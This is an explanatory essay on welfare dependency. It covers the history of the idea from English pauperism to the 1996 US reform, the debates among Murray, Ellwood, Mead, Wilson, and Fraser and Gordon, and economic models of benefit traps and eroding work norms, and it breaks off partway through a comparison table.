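# Welfare dependency and dependency traps: the debate, the evidence, and what it implies for reliance on a superintelligent provider

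## What the dependency claim says and who disputes it

Welfare dependency means long reliance on public support by people of working age, and usually also the harm that such reliance supposedly does to them. Welfare here means government benefits paid only to people with low incomes. In the United States, where the term "welfare dependency" caught on in the 1980s, welfare mostly meant cash aid to single mothers. Critics of that aid argued that years of living on it weakened people's will to work, and that their children grew up to live the same way. Their opponents answered that there were too few jobs, that work paid hardly better than benefits, or that the word "dependency" was itself a large part of the problem. Critics still make this complaint thirty years after Congress rewrote the American system. Independent Women's *2026 Marks 30 Years of Welfare Expansions and Reforms* (2026) describes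 tens of millions of people as reliant on the government "without an off-ramp".

### Four claims under one name

People use "welfare dependency" for at least four claims. Economic dependence means that some people draw much of their income from benefits over a long period, for whatever reason. A dependency trap means that receiving support now makes a person more likely to need it or take it later. Psychological dependency means that support has made people lose their will, their confidence or their belief that they ought to work. Intergenerational transmission means that a parent's time on benefits causes the child to spend time on benefits too, beyond the effect of the poverty they share.

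Any of these can be true while the others are false. A woman with a chronic illness may draw benefits for twenty years because she is ill, and the benefits may have done nothing to keep her on them. People can also be trapped without any damage to their character, since employers may simply distrust a long gap in a work record. And a recipient's daughter may claim benefits because she went to a bad school. So a figure on how long people stay on benefits is evidence about economic dependence, but on its own it is almost no evidence about their will to work.

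Writers on welfare dependency have long conflated one claim with another. Arthur, in *Welfare dependency*, a history of the idea published by the Australian Parliament, quotes a social work teacher who complained in 1960 that the public assumed people on assistance were lazier and weaker merely because they needed money. Arthur also quotes a warning from David Ellwood and Mary Jo Bane, two leading American welfare researchers, that "dependency" is "sometimes nothing more than a synonym for long-term welfare use". More commonly, they added, people apply the word to those who could conceivably support themselves but don't, and then it implies blame.

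A 1994 law requires the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to report every year on "welfare dependence". A bipartisan advisory board proposed counting a family as dependent if more than half of its income in a year comes from cash aid, food stamps or Supplemental Security Income (SSI, a benefit for poor people who are old or disabled), and if that welfare income is not associated with work activities (*Indicators of Welfare Dependence*, 2007). The published rate leaves out the work condition. Using this looser definition, HHS's *Welfare Indicators and Risk Factors* (2026) counts 3.7 percent of the population, or 12.2 million people, as dependent in 2023. That year, 20.9 percent of the population lived in households that received something from these programmes. The dependency rate was also 3.7 percent in 2004, according to *Indicators of Welfare Dependence* (2007), a brief from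 ASPE, the department's planning office. It rose to 5.3 percent in 2010 before falling again.

This measure covers only economic dependence within a single year, and critics of welfare have never been satisfied with it. Charles Murray, the best known of them, wrote in 1986 that dependency is "a state of mind as much as it is an economic plight", in a passage that Arthur reproduces. Murray would not count a paraplegic living on a disability cheque, though HHS does. He might count a full-time worker in a subsidised flat, whom HHS would normally miss. He thought it naive to believe that any variable then in use came close to measuring what he meant. He may be right, but without such a variable the claim is very hard to test.

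### From pauperism to the 1996 law

The worry about welfare dependency is much older than the phrase. Kondratas, in *The Political Economy of Work-for-Welfare*, traces it to the parish workhouses of Elizabethan England. In the nineteenth century the word was pauperism, and it had the same two meanings that dependency has now. A pauper was anyone on poor relief, and also a person whom relief had ruined. Arthur collects examples of this thinking. Under what historians call the Speenhamland system, English parishes topped up farm labourers' wages according to the price of bread and the size of the family. George Pinckard, a physician, wrote in 1825 that this had broken the labourers' independent spirit, though he added that they were not to blame. The Poor Law of 1834 made relief conditional on entering a workhouse, to deter people from asking for it. Later writers compared character to a muscle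 that wastes in a sling, and pauperism to a fire that spreads from house to house. Some of these critics knew that poverty had economic causes. Robert Hunter, an American socialist, blamed it on dangerous trades and bad housing in 1904, but still held that charity destroyed the self-respect of the people it reached.

Franklin Roosevelt told Congress in 1935 that relief was "a narcotic, a subtle destroyer of the human spirit", and that able-bodied people should have jobs instead. That same year, his administration created Aid to Dependent Children, the programme Americans later called welfare. Later renamed Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), it paid cash to poor families with children, nearly all of them headed by single mothers. People saw no contradiction because they did not expect those mothers to work, and Roosevelt's labour secretary classed them as unemployable.

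Over the next three decades both the recipients and the expectation changed. Many widows moved to a separate insurance scheme after 1939, which left AFDC with more divorced, deserted and unmarried mothers, and black mothers gained access to aid that states had largely kept from them. In response, 23 states adopted "suitable home" laws between the late 1940s and the early 1960s, according to CLASP (2026), an anti-poverty group. These laws let officials refuse a mother aid on moral grounds, and a man's presence in the house was enough to suggest immorality. Meanwhile more mothers were taking jobs, and by the 1980s few people still thought that single mothers should be exempt from work.

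Part of the dependency claim also came from the left. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the anthropologist Oscar Lewis and the socialist writer Michael Harrington described a culture of poverty, a set of habits and expectations that kept poor people from taking chances when they came. Both traced it to lack of opportunity, and Harrington wanted a larger welfare state. Conservatives kept the part about habits and used it to argue that government programmes could not work. Arthur's history shows that moral and religious conservatives, who spoke of virtue and self-control, put dependency on the agenda in the 1980s. It was never mainly an economists' cause. Milton Friedman, the leading free-market economist of the time, thought that poor people lacked money and proposed giving it to them.

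Bill Clinton then promised to "end welfare as we know it". *Ending Welfare* (1995) quotes the aim that no one able to work should be able to stay on welfare forever. The law Clinton signed on 22 August 1996 replaced AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF). Under TANF, each state receives a federal block grant and sets most of the rules, but it must engage adult recipients in work activities. *The Essence Dialogue* (Funderburg, 1997) reports that the law required nearly all adults to find work after two years on aid and limited virtually every family to five years of aid in a lifetime. According to HHS, the share of Americans on the programme fell from 4.0 percent in 1997 to 0.8 percent in 2024. There is dispute over how much of the fall the law caused and what became of the families.

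### Murray and Ellwood: bad incentives, or bad choices

Murray's book *Losing Ground* (1984) supplied much of the argument for reform. The argument is strong because it doesn't assume that poor people had a defect of character to begin with. In *The War on Poverty*, an essay condensed from the book, Murray (1984) takes up the old dilemma of how a society can look after people who cannot help being poor without encouraging others to become poor. Before about 1965, he argues, American policy kept that risk small by giving little and attaching conditions. Then officials and intellectuals decided that "the system" was to blame for poverty, loosened the rules and extended aid to millions more. Federal social spending quadrupled in real terms between 1968 and 1980, yet 13 percent of Americans were poor in both years. Murray cared more about what he called latent poverty, the share of people who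 would be poor without government payments. It fell from about a third of the population in 1950 to 18 percent in 1968, then rose to 22 percent by 1980.

To show the mechanism, Murray invented a young couple, Harold and Phyllis, who are expecting a baby, and asked what would pay them best under the rules of 1960 and then under those of 1970. In the key passage, reprinted on the website Mormonr, the "economically logical step" under the new rules is for Phyllis to have the baby and claim benefits, and for the two to live together unmarried while Harold takes jobs now and then. Murray says the rules reward moving in and out of work more than never working. The example is not a measurement, as he admitted two years later. *No, Welfare Isn't Really the Problem* (The Public Interest, 1986) described the accounts of welfare's critics, including his own, as "expository and speculative", and those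 of their opponents as generally quantitative.

His strongest opponents had much the same picture of human behaviour. In *The origins of "dependency"*, a review for the federal government at the end of the 1980s, Ellwood tested three explanations of long-term welfare use: choices, confidence and culture. The evidence best supported choices. In his words, "reasonable people face unreasonable choices". He used a congressional committee's figures for a mother of two in Pennsylvania in January 1989. At the minimum wage, she gained almost nothing by working. If she earned $10,000 a year, well above what the minimum wage would bring, she ended up only about $1,500 better off than if she had stayed at home, and she lost her public health insurance. At $15,000, the gain was about $2,500.

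Economists divide the effect of such a benefit on work into two parts. The income effect is that a person with other income can afford to work less, as a lottery winner can. The substitution effect comes from losing benefit as earnings rise. The Pennsylvania mother kept about 15 cents of each dollar of the first $10,000 she earned, so an extra hour of work brought in little money for an hour away from her children. Friedman's negative income tax guaranteed a minimum income and withdrew it gradually, so that earning more always left a person better off. This weakens the substitution effect for people at the bottom, but it doesn't change the income effect, and it brings people further up the earnings scale into the scheme, some of whom may then cut their hours. Neither effect requires any change in a person's character, and if nothing else has changed, both should end when the benefit does.

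Ellwood and Murray disagree about how large welfare's effects are and what to do about them. Murray's reasoning led him to favour abolishing welfare for working-age people. Ellwood found that even large changes in benefit levels affected behaviour only slightly, and that most studies found small effects on family structure, which Murray's example of Harold and Phyllis was meant to explain. He admitted that his own preferred model explained marriage and teenage births poorly. He also thought it "ludicrous" to deny that motivation and self-worth affect what people on welfare do, though researchers had not managed to show this.

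### Mead and Wilson: are the jobs there?

Lawrence Mead, a political scientist, thought that both sides focused too much on incentives. According to Dissent's *The Poverty Debate*, his book *Beyond Entitlement* (1986) laid the intellectual foundation for workfare, the policy of requiring work in return for benefits. Mead argued that poor people believe in work as much as anyone but have stopped believing that they can manage it. If that is so, offering a training course or a slightly better wage will not do much, because people who expect to fail will turn the offer down. A work requirement would push them to do what they already think they should. Mead's *Raising work levels among the poor* later restated the premise that few poor adults work regularly and that this is hard to attribute to low wages or a lack of jobs.

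The sociologist William Julius Wilson's book *The Truly Disadvantaged* (1987) described northern cities that had lost the factory jobs open to people without much schooling. *American Social Policy and the Ghetto Underclass*, an extract from the book, adds that black families of all classes had once lived in the same districts. When those with good jobs moved out, the people who stayed lost contacts who had helped them find work. Wilson did not deny that attitudes in such places could sour, but he thought the loss of work was the cause.

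In *The obligation to work and the availability of jobs*, Mead and Wilson (1987) debated whether poor people could find work. Mead cited a survey in which 71 percent of inner-city black youths said that a minimum-wage job was fairly easy to find, and official figures in which only 11 percent of poor people who did no work gave inability to find it as the main reason. Wilson replied that the survey came with a warning that such jobs would not be so easy to find if all the youths looked for them at once. Mead also cited a New York study that found hardly any fall in the share of low-skilled jobs, but Wilson pointed out that it counted any job requiring less than eighteen months of specific prior training as low-skilled. Wilson had the stronger argument on both the survey and the New York study.

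On other points, the same fact fit both men's explanations. The Work Incentive program was supposed to move AFDC recipients into jobs, but on average only about 18 percent of participants entered one. Wilson blamed a shortage of vacancies. Mead, who had studied the program in New York, thought the result depended most on whether the local office expected its clients to work, and less on the job market and the clients' skills.

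By the end, Mead and Wilson disagreed less than it first seemed. Mead granted that the better-paid jobs had gone, and he was willing to have government provide child care and, if necessary, jobs. Wilson accepted workfare that came with real training, as one part of a larger programme. They still disagreed about whether a poor mother or an unemployed man should have to take a bad job. Mead himself called that a matter of social standards rather than economic facts, so no study will settle it.

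### Fraser and Gordon, and the people nobody calls dependent

When people call a mother on welfare dependent, they mean it as a criticism. Hardly anyone says the same of retired people, who live on public money, often for decades, or of children supported by their parents or heirs living on inheritances.

Fraser, a philosopher, and Gordon, a historian, answer with a history of the word in *A Genealogy of Dependency* (1994). In preindustrial England, being dependent meant working for someone else for a living. Nearly everyone did, and there was no shame in it. As wage earners won the vote and came to count as independent, the word shifted to people outside wage labour and gained a new sense of a weak or needy character. American reformers in the 1890s chose "dependent" as a kinder word than "pauper", but it came to carry a stigma too. Fraser and Gordon argue that speakers now move from the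 economic sense to the psychological one without noticing, so a poor woman's relation to a welfare office comes to look like a flaw in her.

They also point to how differently the programmes treat people. The New Deal set up old-age and unemployment insurance as rights, without home visits or inquiries into recipients' morals. It subjected poor mothers to means tests and supervision, and paid them very little. Retired people look independent partly because the government designed their programme to look earned. The welfare rights movement of the 1960s concluded that welfare recipients really depended on the caseworker's whim, and that they needed a firmer right to the money.

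This is a strong account of why some people are labelled dependent and others are not. It can't show that receiving welfare for a long time is harmless. Fraser and Gordon disclaim any causal analysis, and they accept that being on AFDC may demoralise people in many cases.

Arthur records how critics of welfare have replied to this puzzle. Irving Kristol, a neoconservative editor, called dependency natural in the old and the disabled, and unnatural in people who had brought it on themselves. Peter Saunders, a researcher who helped bring the idea to Australia, said that the idle rich were no concern of policy because the state does not pay for them. These are fair answers to the question of who deserves public money, but they don't address the psychological claim, because if unearned income weakens the will, a trust fund should weaken it too.

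A defender of the claim can accept that, and some come close to doing so. The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb thought that affluence had eroded self-restraint throughout American society and had hurt the poor most. Alternatively, a defender can say that the harm comes from living on benefits when everyone around you expects you to work. Then the same cheque would do no damage to a mother in 1935 but a good deal to her granddaughter in 1990, and the cause would be the broken expectation more than the money.

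### Selection, and how to get round it

Almost every dispute about evidence in this field is about selection. Even before their first payment, people who go on benefits are more likely than others to be ill, to have left school early, or to have small children and no partner. If they do badly later, the cause may be the benefit or those earlier differences.

The share of recipients who leave a benefit each year can fall even if receiving it does not make anyone less likely to leave. Suppose that 100 people start on a benefit. Half have recent work experience and a 50 percent chance of leaving in any given year. The other half are in poor health and have a 10 percent chance. In the first year, 30 percent of the group leave. In the second year, 24 percent of those who remain leave, and in the third year, 19 percent. The rate falls because people with better prospects tend to leave earlier,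 although nobody's chances have changed. Economists use "unobserved heterogeneity" to mean lasting differences between people that the data do not record, and "state dependence" to mean the part of persistence that past receipt causes, which is the only part that makes a trap.

Researchers can control for health, schooling and other characteristics, but only if someone recorded them. A randomised trial avoids this limit by using a lottery to decide who gets the benefit. The two groups will then be alike on average in everything, including what nobody recorded, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the benefit. Where no one can run a lottery, researchers may be able to use a natural experiment, such as when one state raises its payments and its neighbour does not, or when a new rule applies only to people who claim after a certain date. The comparison is good as long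 as the change had nothing to do with the people it affected.

A trial pays a few hundred or a few thousand people for a few years. It can show how a person responds to money, but it will probably miss any change in what a whole neighbourhood thinks about work, because the neighbourhood isn't in the trial.

### What would tell the positions apart

If a government cut benefits and changed nothing else, Murray would predict a large return to work and marriage. Ellwood would expect a modest response, because low pay, the need for child care and the loss of health insurance would still make it hard to leave welfare. He would expect a larger response if work paid better, and he would expect those who leave welfare through earnings to be mainly women with schooling, work experience and older children.

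Mead alone expects that requiring recipients to work would raise employment substantially if benefits, wages and the local economy stayed the same. Wilson feared that recipients would mostly take jobs from others nearly as badly off, which an economist quoted in Mead and Wilson called "musical underclass." The two also disagree about what would happen in a boom, with plenty of unskilled jobs close by and no new rules. Wilson expects people in poor districts to take the jobs, while Mead expects many to stay out of work until someone insists. Even then, Mead doubts that they would keep working once the supervision ended.

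Fraser and Gordon make no forecasts, but their account implies that if recipients got the same money as a right, without the inspections and the stigma, much of the demoralisation should disappear. Murray's view implies that the demoralisation should get worse, because the benefit would be more attractive.

The psychological claim can be tested by following people over time. If support damages people, then among those who started out alike, the ones who have received it longer should find it harder to leave, and some of the effect should remain after the money stops. The evidence available to Ellwood did not strongly support this, since most recipients found it hard from the first day to earn enough to leave welfare. If the damage also passes to children, the children of recipients should claim more as adults than equally poor children whose parents never claimed. Ellwood complained that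 people who favoured the confidence and culture explanations seldom made such definite predictions. They had used the same theory of lost confidence to argue both for giving recipients more freedom and for giving them stricter obligations.

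## How a dependency trap could form

Economists and critics of welfare have proposed several ways that drawing a benefit this year could make people more likely to draw it next year. These range from simple arithmetic to changes in what a society thinks of people who don't work, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### When work barely pays

Means-tested benefits shrink as the recipient earns more. Suppose that a mother gets $800 a month if she doesn't work, and that the welfare office takes back 67 cents of every dollar she earns. She finds a job that pays $1,000 a month, and travel and child care cost her $200. The office cuts her benefit by $670, to $130. She ends up with 1,000 + 130 − 200 = $930, so the job makes her $130 a month better off. If she works 160 hours a month, she gains about 81 cents an hour. If her costs stay at $200 however little she works, any job that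 pays less than about $606 a month leaves her poorer than not working. That includes most part-time work, which someone returning after a long absence might try first.

The 67 cents comes from American law. Under the "thirty and a third" rule, adopted in 1967, AFDC offices ignored the first $30 of a recipient's monthly earnings and a third of the rest. Christopher Jencks, a sociologist who reviewed *Losing Ground* for The New York Review of Books, gives the example of Sharon, an imaginary laundry worker in Oregon with three children. In 1970 she took home $250 a month, while a mother like her with no job got $225 from AFDC. The rule let Sharon collect $78 on top of her pay, so she had $328, or $103 more than the mother without a job. In 1981 Congress replaced the rule with a dollar-for-dollar cut for recipients who worked regularly. Under that change, the mother in the first example would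 gain nothing from her job.

A government can fix this by withdrawing the benefit more slowly, by paying for child care or by raising low wages. If the office took back 33 cents of each dollar she earned instead of 67, the mother would gain $470 a month from the same job, though the benefit would reach people earning up to about $2,400 a month. Abolishing the benefit would raise her gain to $800 but leave her with nothing if she couldn't find a job.

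Benefit withdrawal creates a trap, though, only if staying out of work this year makes next year's job offers worse. Otherwise, a woman who has claimed for ten years and one who started claiming yesterday would gain the same amount from taking a job, and if the rule changed tomorrow, they would have the same reason to take it.

The 1981 change was a natural test of the arithmetic, and many economists expected recipients with jobs to quit. *Losing Ground: A Critique* (McLanahan, Cain and colleagues, 1985) reports that numerous studies found they did not. Working recipients kept working, and those without jobs kept finding them at the same rate. Its explanation is that recipients worked to gain skills, or to show future employers that they were employable. If so, they were looking further ahead than a single month, and the monthly calculation exaggerates how much the rule discouraged them.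 But it would also mean that a job today leads to a better one later, so anyone the rule did discourage would lose future prospects as well, and the disincentive could become a trap.

### Harold and Phyllis against the record

Murray's imaginary couple, Harold and Phyllis, face the same kind of calculation about marriage as well as work. In 1960, by Jencks's summary, Phyllis could get about $70 a week from AFDC in 1984 money, but she couldn't add wages to it or live with a man. If she married Harold and he took a minimum-wage job, they would have $124. By 1970 her benefits were worth about as much as that job, and the Supreme Court had struck down the rule against living with a man. Murray writes in *Losing Ground* (1984) that marriage now "buys Phyllis nothing". Harold's job was less secure than her benefit, and he would control the pay cheque. If they stayed single, whatever he earned came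 on top of her benefit.

Jencks thinks this gets Harold wrong. If Harold cared only about income, he would have left Phyllis in 1960 too, since supporting a wife and child lowered his standard of living in either year. Most real couples in this position also don't set up house together. In 1975, three-quarters of first-time unmarried mothers lived with their parents for the year after the birth. The law still required Phyllis to report any money Harold gave her, though after 1965 the welfare office was much less likely to catch her if she lied.

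McLanahan and colleagues object to Murray's statistics. He relied on the share of births that were to unmarried women, which jumped in the mid-1960s. Among black women, however, the number of births per 1,000 unmarried women had levelled off by 1960 and fell after 1965. The share rose because fewer women were marrying and married couples were having fewer children. Marriage declined even faster among middle-class women, who had nothing to gain from welfare.

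The main objection to Murray's argument is that the timing doesn't fit. McLanahan and colleagues report that, in 1984 dollars, AFDC and food stamps together were worth $6,715 a year to a family of four with no other income in 1960, $8,894 in 1972 and $6,955 in 1984. Nearly all of the increase had been lost by 1984. If the incentives Murray calculated had been driving behaviour, work and marriage should have recovered after 1972. Instead, the share of families with children headed by women rose from 10.7 percent in 1968 to 20.8 percent in 1983. Unemployment among nonwhite men aged 18 and 19 rose from 26.3 percent in 1972 to 32.6 percent in 1980, though it had fallen between 1960 and 1968, while benefits were rising.

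The part about families is solid. *Welfare Benefits and Female Headship in U.S. Time Series* calls it undisputed that benefits fell, even relative to wages, while female headship rose. It also notes that comparisons between states still find some effect of benefits on marriage and fertility, so benefits most likely had a small effect that something larger outweighed. The part about work is weaker. Few of those young men could claim AFDC themselves, and unemployment figures leave out anyone who has stopped looking for a job. The economy was also getting worse, with unemployment among all men rising from 5.0 to 6.9 percent over the same eight years. Lower benefits could have drawn some people back to work without changing the totals noticeably. Murray could add that the dollar value of benefits went back down but the looser rules of the late 1960s largely stayed. Still, it's hard to see the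 financial incentives he calculated as the main cause. Ellwood and the economist Lawrence Summers similarly found little evidence that government deserved the blame for the problems of single mothers or unemployed black youths.

Murray has one more possible reply to the timing objection. The objection assumes that people who stopped working when benefits rose would start again when benefits fell. They might not if some change in them or in their circumstances had become hard to reverse.

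### What time on benefits can do to a person

Murray held that Harold and Phyllis made choices that helped them in the short run but ruined them later. Glen Cain, an economist who wrote part of the critique by McLanahan and colleagues, objected that this makes poor people rational only for the "fleeting short run". Cain is right that Murray assumes this, but the argument also works if people plan ahead with incomplete information. A woman of nineteen may not know how employers will treat her at thirty.

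Lost skills are the clearest example of how a trap could form. At the start, the mother with the $800 benefit would be $130 a month better off with a job. If the wage she could earn falls by 5 percent for each year she is out of work, after five years she could earn $774 a month, and her gain from working would be $55. After ten years she could earn $599, and she would lose money by working, even though her attitude to work hasn't changed. The loss of skill and the withdrawal rule cause this together, since without the rule she would still gain about $400 a month from a job in the tenth year.

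Any long absence from work could erode a person's skills. A mother supported by her husband loses hers as fast as one supported by welfare. Welfare therefore causes this loss only to the extent that it keeps recipients out of work, and a recipient with a part-time job may avoid it. Training or a temporary subsidised job should restore the lost skills.

Employers may also be less willing to hire her, even if her skills haven't declined. They can't see whether an applicant is reliable, so they may treat a long gap in her work record as a warning. That makes sense only if less reliable workers are more likely to have gaps, so a gap should count for less in a deep recession, when many good workers have one. A reference from even a short job could be enough to reassure employers, which is one reason a recipient might keep a job that adds almost nothing to her income after her benefits are reduced.

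Lost confidence is harder to identify. After twenty rejections from employers, a mother may stop applying, even for jobs she would get. This is a dependency trap only if time on benefits makes her underestimate her chances. If it does, a few successes should restore her confidence. Cutting her benefit would make her apply for jobs without ensuring that she gets one, and another string of rejections could leave her worse off than before.

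Finally, the first claim may make the next one easier. Jencks remarks that women like Sharon often gave up their $78 a month because they would have had to become "welfare mothers", with the humiliation and hassle that involved. Suppose that, for a worker, the time and shame of a first claim are as bad as losing $500, and those of any later claim are as bad as losing $100. If she loses her job for a few weeks and could get $300 in benefits, she will claim only if she has claimed before.

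Receiving welfare has then made her more likely to receive it again, but only because she has learned how to get help, and it hasn't damaged her. She will return to the rolls more readily than someone who has never claimed, but there is no reason to expect her to leave more slowly. This fits rather well with Murray's own view that the rules encouraged people to move in and out of work. A government might also prefer to leave this trap alone, since the obvious way to remove it is to make the first claim as easy as the second, and more people would then claim.

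### When claiming becomes ordinary

In all of these cases the change happens to the recipient herself or to her record, but her neighbours could change too. Murray (1986), in *Losing Ground Two Years Later*, wrote about what he called status rewards. A man with a menial job earns respect as well as money if people say that "he takes care of his own", but he loses respect if they call him a chump for doing it. Murray wanted social scientists to find out where such judgements come from and how they change.

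Three economists later turned a similar idea into a formal model. Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (1999), in *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State*, assume that living off one's own work is a social norm, and that each person feels it more intensely the more people keep to it. In a simplified version, a worker with wage *w* keeps (1 − *t*)*w* after tax at rate *t*. Someone on benefits gets a transfer *T*, but feels a discomfort *s*(*x*) that shrinks as the share *x* of people living on benefits grows. A person works if

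(1 − *t*)*w* > *T* − *s*(*x*).

Everyone whose pay is too low to satisfy this lives on benefits. Their share has to match the *x* that people had in mind when they chose. If *F*(*y*) is the share of people whose after-tax pay is below *y*, the condition is

*x* = *F*(*T* − *s*(*x*)).

Because *x* is on both sides, more than one value can satisfy the equation.

An invented example shows how a dependency trap could form. After-tax wages run evenly from 0 to 100, so 10 percent of people earn less than 10, 20 percent earn less than 20, and so on. The benefit is 50. Living on it causes discomfort equivalent to losing 40 if under 25 percent of people do so, and 10 otherwise. When few people claim, the benefit is worth 50 − 40 = 10 to a claimant, so only the lowest-paid 10 percent take it. That is under 25 percent, so the discomfort stays at 40. When many people claim, the benefit is worth 50 −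 10 = 40, so 40 percent take it and the discomfort stays at 10. Both outcomes are stable, so two countries with the same wages, benefit and kind of people could differ fourfold in how many live on benefits.

If a recession pushes the share of people claiming in the first country from 10 to 30 percent, the discomfort drops to 10, and everyone who earns less than 40 would rather claim. When the jobs come back, the share rises to 40 percent instead of returning to 10. Economists call this hysteresis, a lasting effect of a temporary cause. Cutting the benefit to 40 would lower the share only to 30 percent and leave the norm as weak as before. The benefit has to fall below 35 before fewer than 25 percent claim and the discomfort returns to its earlier level.

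Once the norm has returned, the government can put the benefit back to 50, and only 10 percent of people will take it. A big enough jobs programme could also bring the share taking the benefit below 25 percent for a while, without a cut in benefits. So a collapse in norms is not in itself a reason to make benefits permanently less generous.

This gives Murray an answer to the objection about timing. The real value of AFDC and food stamps fell by about a fifth between 1972 and 1984, and in the example a cut of that size leaves three times as many people on benefits as before the recession. But if people had gone back to work when benefits fell, he would have counted that in his favour too, so anyone who uses hysteresis to explain why people didn't respond needs separate evidence that the norm had weakened.

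The example also depends on the sudden drop in discomfort at 25 percent. If the discomfort instead fell in a straight line, from 40 when nobody claims to 10 when everybody does, only one outcome would be possible, with about 14 percent on benefits, and a recession would have no lasting effect. Raising the benefit from 50 to 60 would push the share to about 29 percent, compared with 24 percent if the discomfort had stayed at its earlier level. The weaker norm makes the response to money bigger, but it doesn't create a trap. A trap requires shame to fall steeply over some range, so it isn't enough to show that people feel less shame when their neighbours also claim, as some British data on the unemployed suggest.

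### Voters, and norms that lag

In the invented example, the benefit stayed the same unless the government changed it. In a democracy, voters have a say in the benefit, and they also pay the taxes that fund it. In *Social Norms and Welfare State Dynamics*, Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (2002) model voters who choose both the tax and the benefit.

Everyone in this later model earns the same wage, set at 1, but people differ in how much they value leisure, written β. Someone who looks for work still ends up without a job with probability ρ. With α as the weight on consumption and γ as the discomfort of breaking the norm, the two choices are worth

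looking for work: (1 − ρ)[α ln(1 − *t*) − β] + ρα ln *T*

not looking: α ln *T* − γ.

Setting the two equal gives a cut-off,

β* = α ln((1 − *t*)/*T*) + γ/(1 − ρ).

People who value leisure less than β* look for work. Higher taxes or benefits lower the cut-off, and a stronger norm raises it. If Φ(β*) is the share of people below it, the share living on benefits is

*x* = 1 − (1 − ρ)Φ(β*),

which includes the unlucky job seekers. Taxes cover the benefits when (1 − *x*)*t* = *xT*. As before, γ shrinks as *x* grows.

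If the norm reacts at once, voters choose lower benefits than they would if it were fixed. They foresee that a higher benefit will bring in more claimants, who will weaken the norm, so the tax bill will grow faster than the benefit. The voter with the median taste for leisure determines the outcome. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the norm starts to weaken when about 20 percent of people are on benefits. Voters choose a 12 percent tax and a benefit worth 42 percent of the wage. About 22 percent of people then live on benefits, nearly all of them job seekers who found no work.

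This restraint weakens if norms change slowly. Suppose today's discomfort depends on how many people lived on benefits in the previous period, as it would if people picked up the norm in childhood and kept it for life. Voters can then raise benefits without immediately weakening the norm, and they do. Taxes and benefits both end up higher than they would if the norm reacted at once.

In the paper's second example, the norm is more sensitive. It starts with a tax of 17 percent, a benefit worth 63 percent of the wage and about 21 percent of people on benefits. Then the risk of unemployment rises from 20 to 23 percent. Over a series of elections the tax settles at 15 percent and the benefit at 20 percent of the wage, yet 43 percent of people live on benefits. By the model's equations, about a quarter of people no longer look for work, up from roughly 2 percent. When the risk goes back to 20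 percent, the norm does not recover, because it carries over from one period to the next.

So voters cut the benefit by about two-thirds, but this didn't preserve the norm. A researcher comparing this society before and after would find high benefits with few claimants, then low benefits with many, and might conclude that generous benefits reduce the number of claimants. If anything like this happens in real countries, simply comparing benefit levels with claimant numbers can't settle the argument either way.

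Lindbeck and colleagues chose their numbers to show what is possible, and did not fit them to any country. Their unemployment risk of 20 percent in normal times is far above what most rich countries have had since the Second World War. The voters in the model also choose what is best for them in the current period and ignore the later effect on the norm. Voters who cared about the next period would probably be more careful.

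Real voters may have other motives as well. By Jencks's figures, the monthly value of AFDC and food stamps for a family of four fell from $577 in 1972 to $495 in 1980, in 1980 dollars, while the average Social Security retirement cheque bought 50 percent more in 1980 than in 1970. Jencks's explanation is that most people think a mother who works should end up clearly better off than one who doesn't, and would object to a system that treated the two alike even if it never led anyone to quit a job. If he's right, the welfare cuts are a sign that voters still held the work norm, even though they look like an attempt to hold back the spiral.

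### Why parents might stop teaching the norm

If people learn the norm as children, it matters what their parents stand to gain by teaching it. Lindbeck and Nyberg take up this question in *Raising Children to Work Hard* (2006) because the number of people on benefits can keep rising for years after governments expand them. Western European governments expanded benefits mostly before 1980, yet the share of working-age people on benefits in the European Union rose from 15 percent in 1980 to 20 percent in 1999. In the United States, it fell from about 15 to 14 percent over the same period. New Zealand introduced a benefit for lone parents in 1973, and the number of claimants grew for eighteen years. The Netherlands relaxed its rules for disability pensions in 1967 and 1973. The share of working-age people drawing one rose from 3.3 to 7.7 percent by 1981, and it was still rising slowly in the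 1990s, after the government had tightened the rules.

Slowly eroding norms would produce this pattern, but so would people gradually learning what benefits they can claim. In New Zealand, growth in the number of lone parents could also have produced it, even if their attitudes to claiming stayed the same. Lindbeck and Nyberg accept that there may be several explanations.

Their model starts from a problem that many parents will recognise. A loving parent can't credibly threaten to let a grown-up child go without. The child knows this and may not try very hard. So the parent brings the child up to feel ashamed of failing to earn a living, and the shame does the job of the threat that the parent would never carry out. It has a cost, because a child who works hard and is unlucky will feel ashamed too. The best amount of shame for the parent to instil turns out to be

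*s* = (ln *C*ₚ)/*a* − ln *C*ₖ,

or zero if that is negative. *C*ₚ is the parent's consumption if the child succeeds, divided by the parent's consumption if the child fails, and *C*ₖ is the same ratio for the child. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is how much the parent cares about the child's welfare. Parents therefore instil more shame when a failure would cost them more, and less when the child already has good financial reasons to succeed.

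Suppose a parent has an income of 3 and an *a* of 0.75, and the child will earn 2 after success and 1 after failure. A parent this well off helps the child in either case, so both ratios are (3 + 2)/(3 + 1) = 1.25, and *s* is about 0.074. If taxes and benefits change the child's income to 1.8 after success and 1.2 after failure, the ratios fall to about 1.14 and *s* to about 0.045, so the parent instils 40 percent less shame. Other families now bear part of the cost of the child's failure. The parent would still like other families' children to grow up hard-working, since those children will be paying the taxes. All parents face the same incentive, so they free-ride on one another's efforts at upbringing.

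This result holds only for parents rich enough to help a child who succeeds as well as one who fails. For parents who would help only after a failure, more generous insurance can strengthen or weaken the norm. In the model, parents too poor to help instil no shame, with or without insurance, because the child's failure costs them nothing and shame would only make the child unhappy. Critics of welfare usually tell nearly the opposite story, in which the damage starts in poor families on benefits. But poor parents may have reasons to instil shame that the model leaves out. Lindbeck and Nyberg mention that parents may want children to share their values, or may feel that a child's success reflects on them.

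The upbringing model could also produce a downward spiral. If shame depends on other people's disapproval, and only those who follow the norm disapprove, then each additional failure makes failing less shameful for everyone else. But Lindbeck and Nyberg prove that small disturbances die out as long as every child has at least an even chance of success. In a society where most people who try can find decent work, only a large shock or a slow change in what parents teach could start the spiral.

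### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, and more than one would make past recipients more likely to claim again than similar people who had never claimed. The mechanisms differ more in who responds, how soon, and what would reverse the effect.

| Mechanism | What would remove it | What researchers should find if it is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit withdrawal | Slower withdrawal, cheaper child care or higher wages | New and long-term recipients with the same prospects respond alike, soon after the rules change |
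| Lost skills | Training or work experience | Wage offers fall with time out of work, even for people who never drew a benefit |
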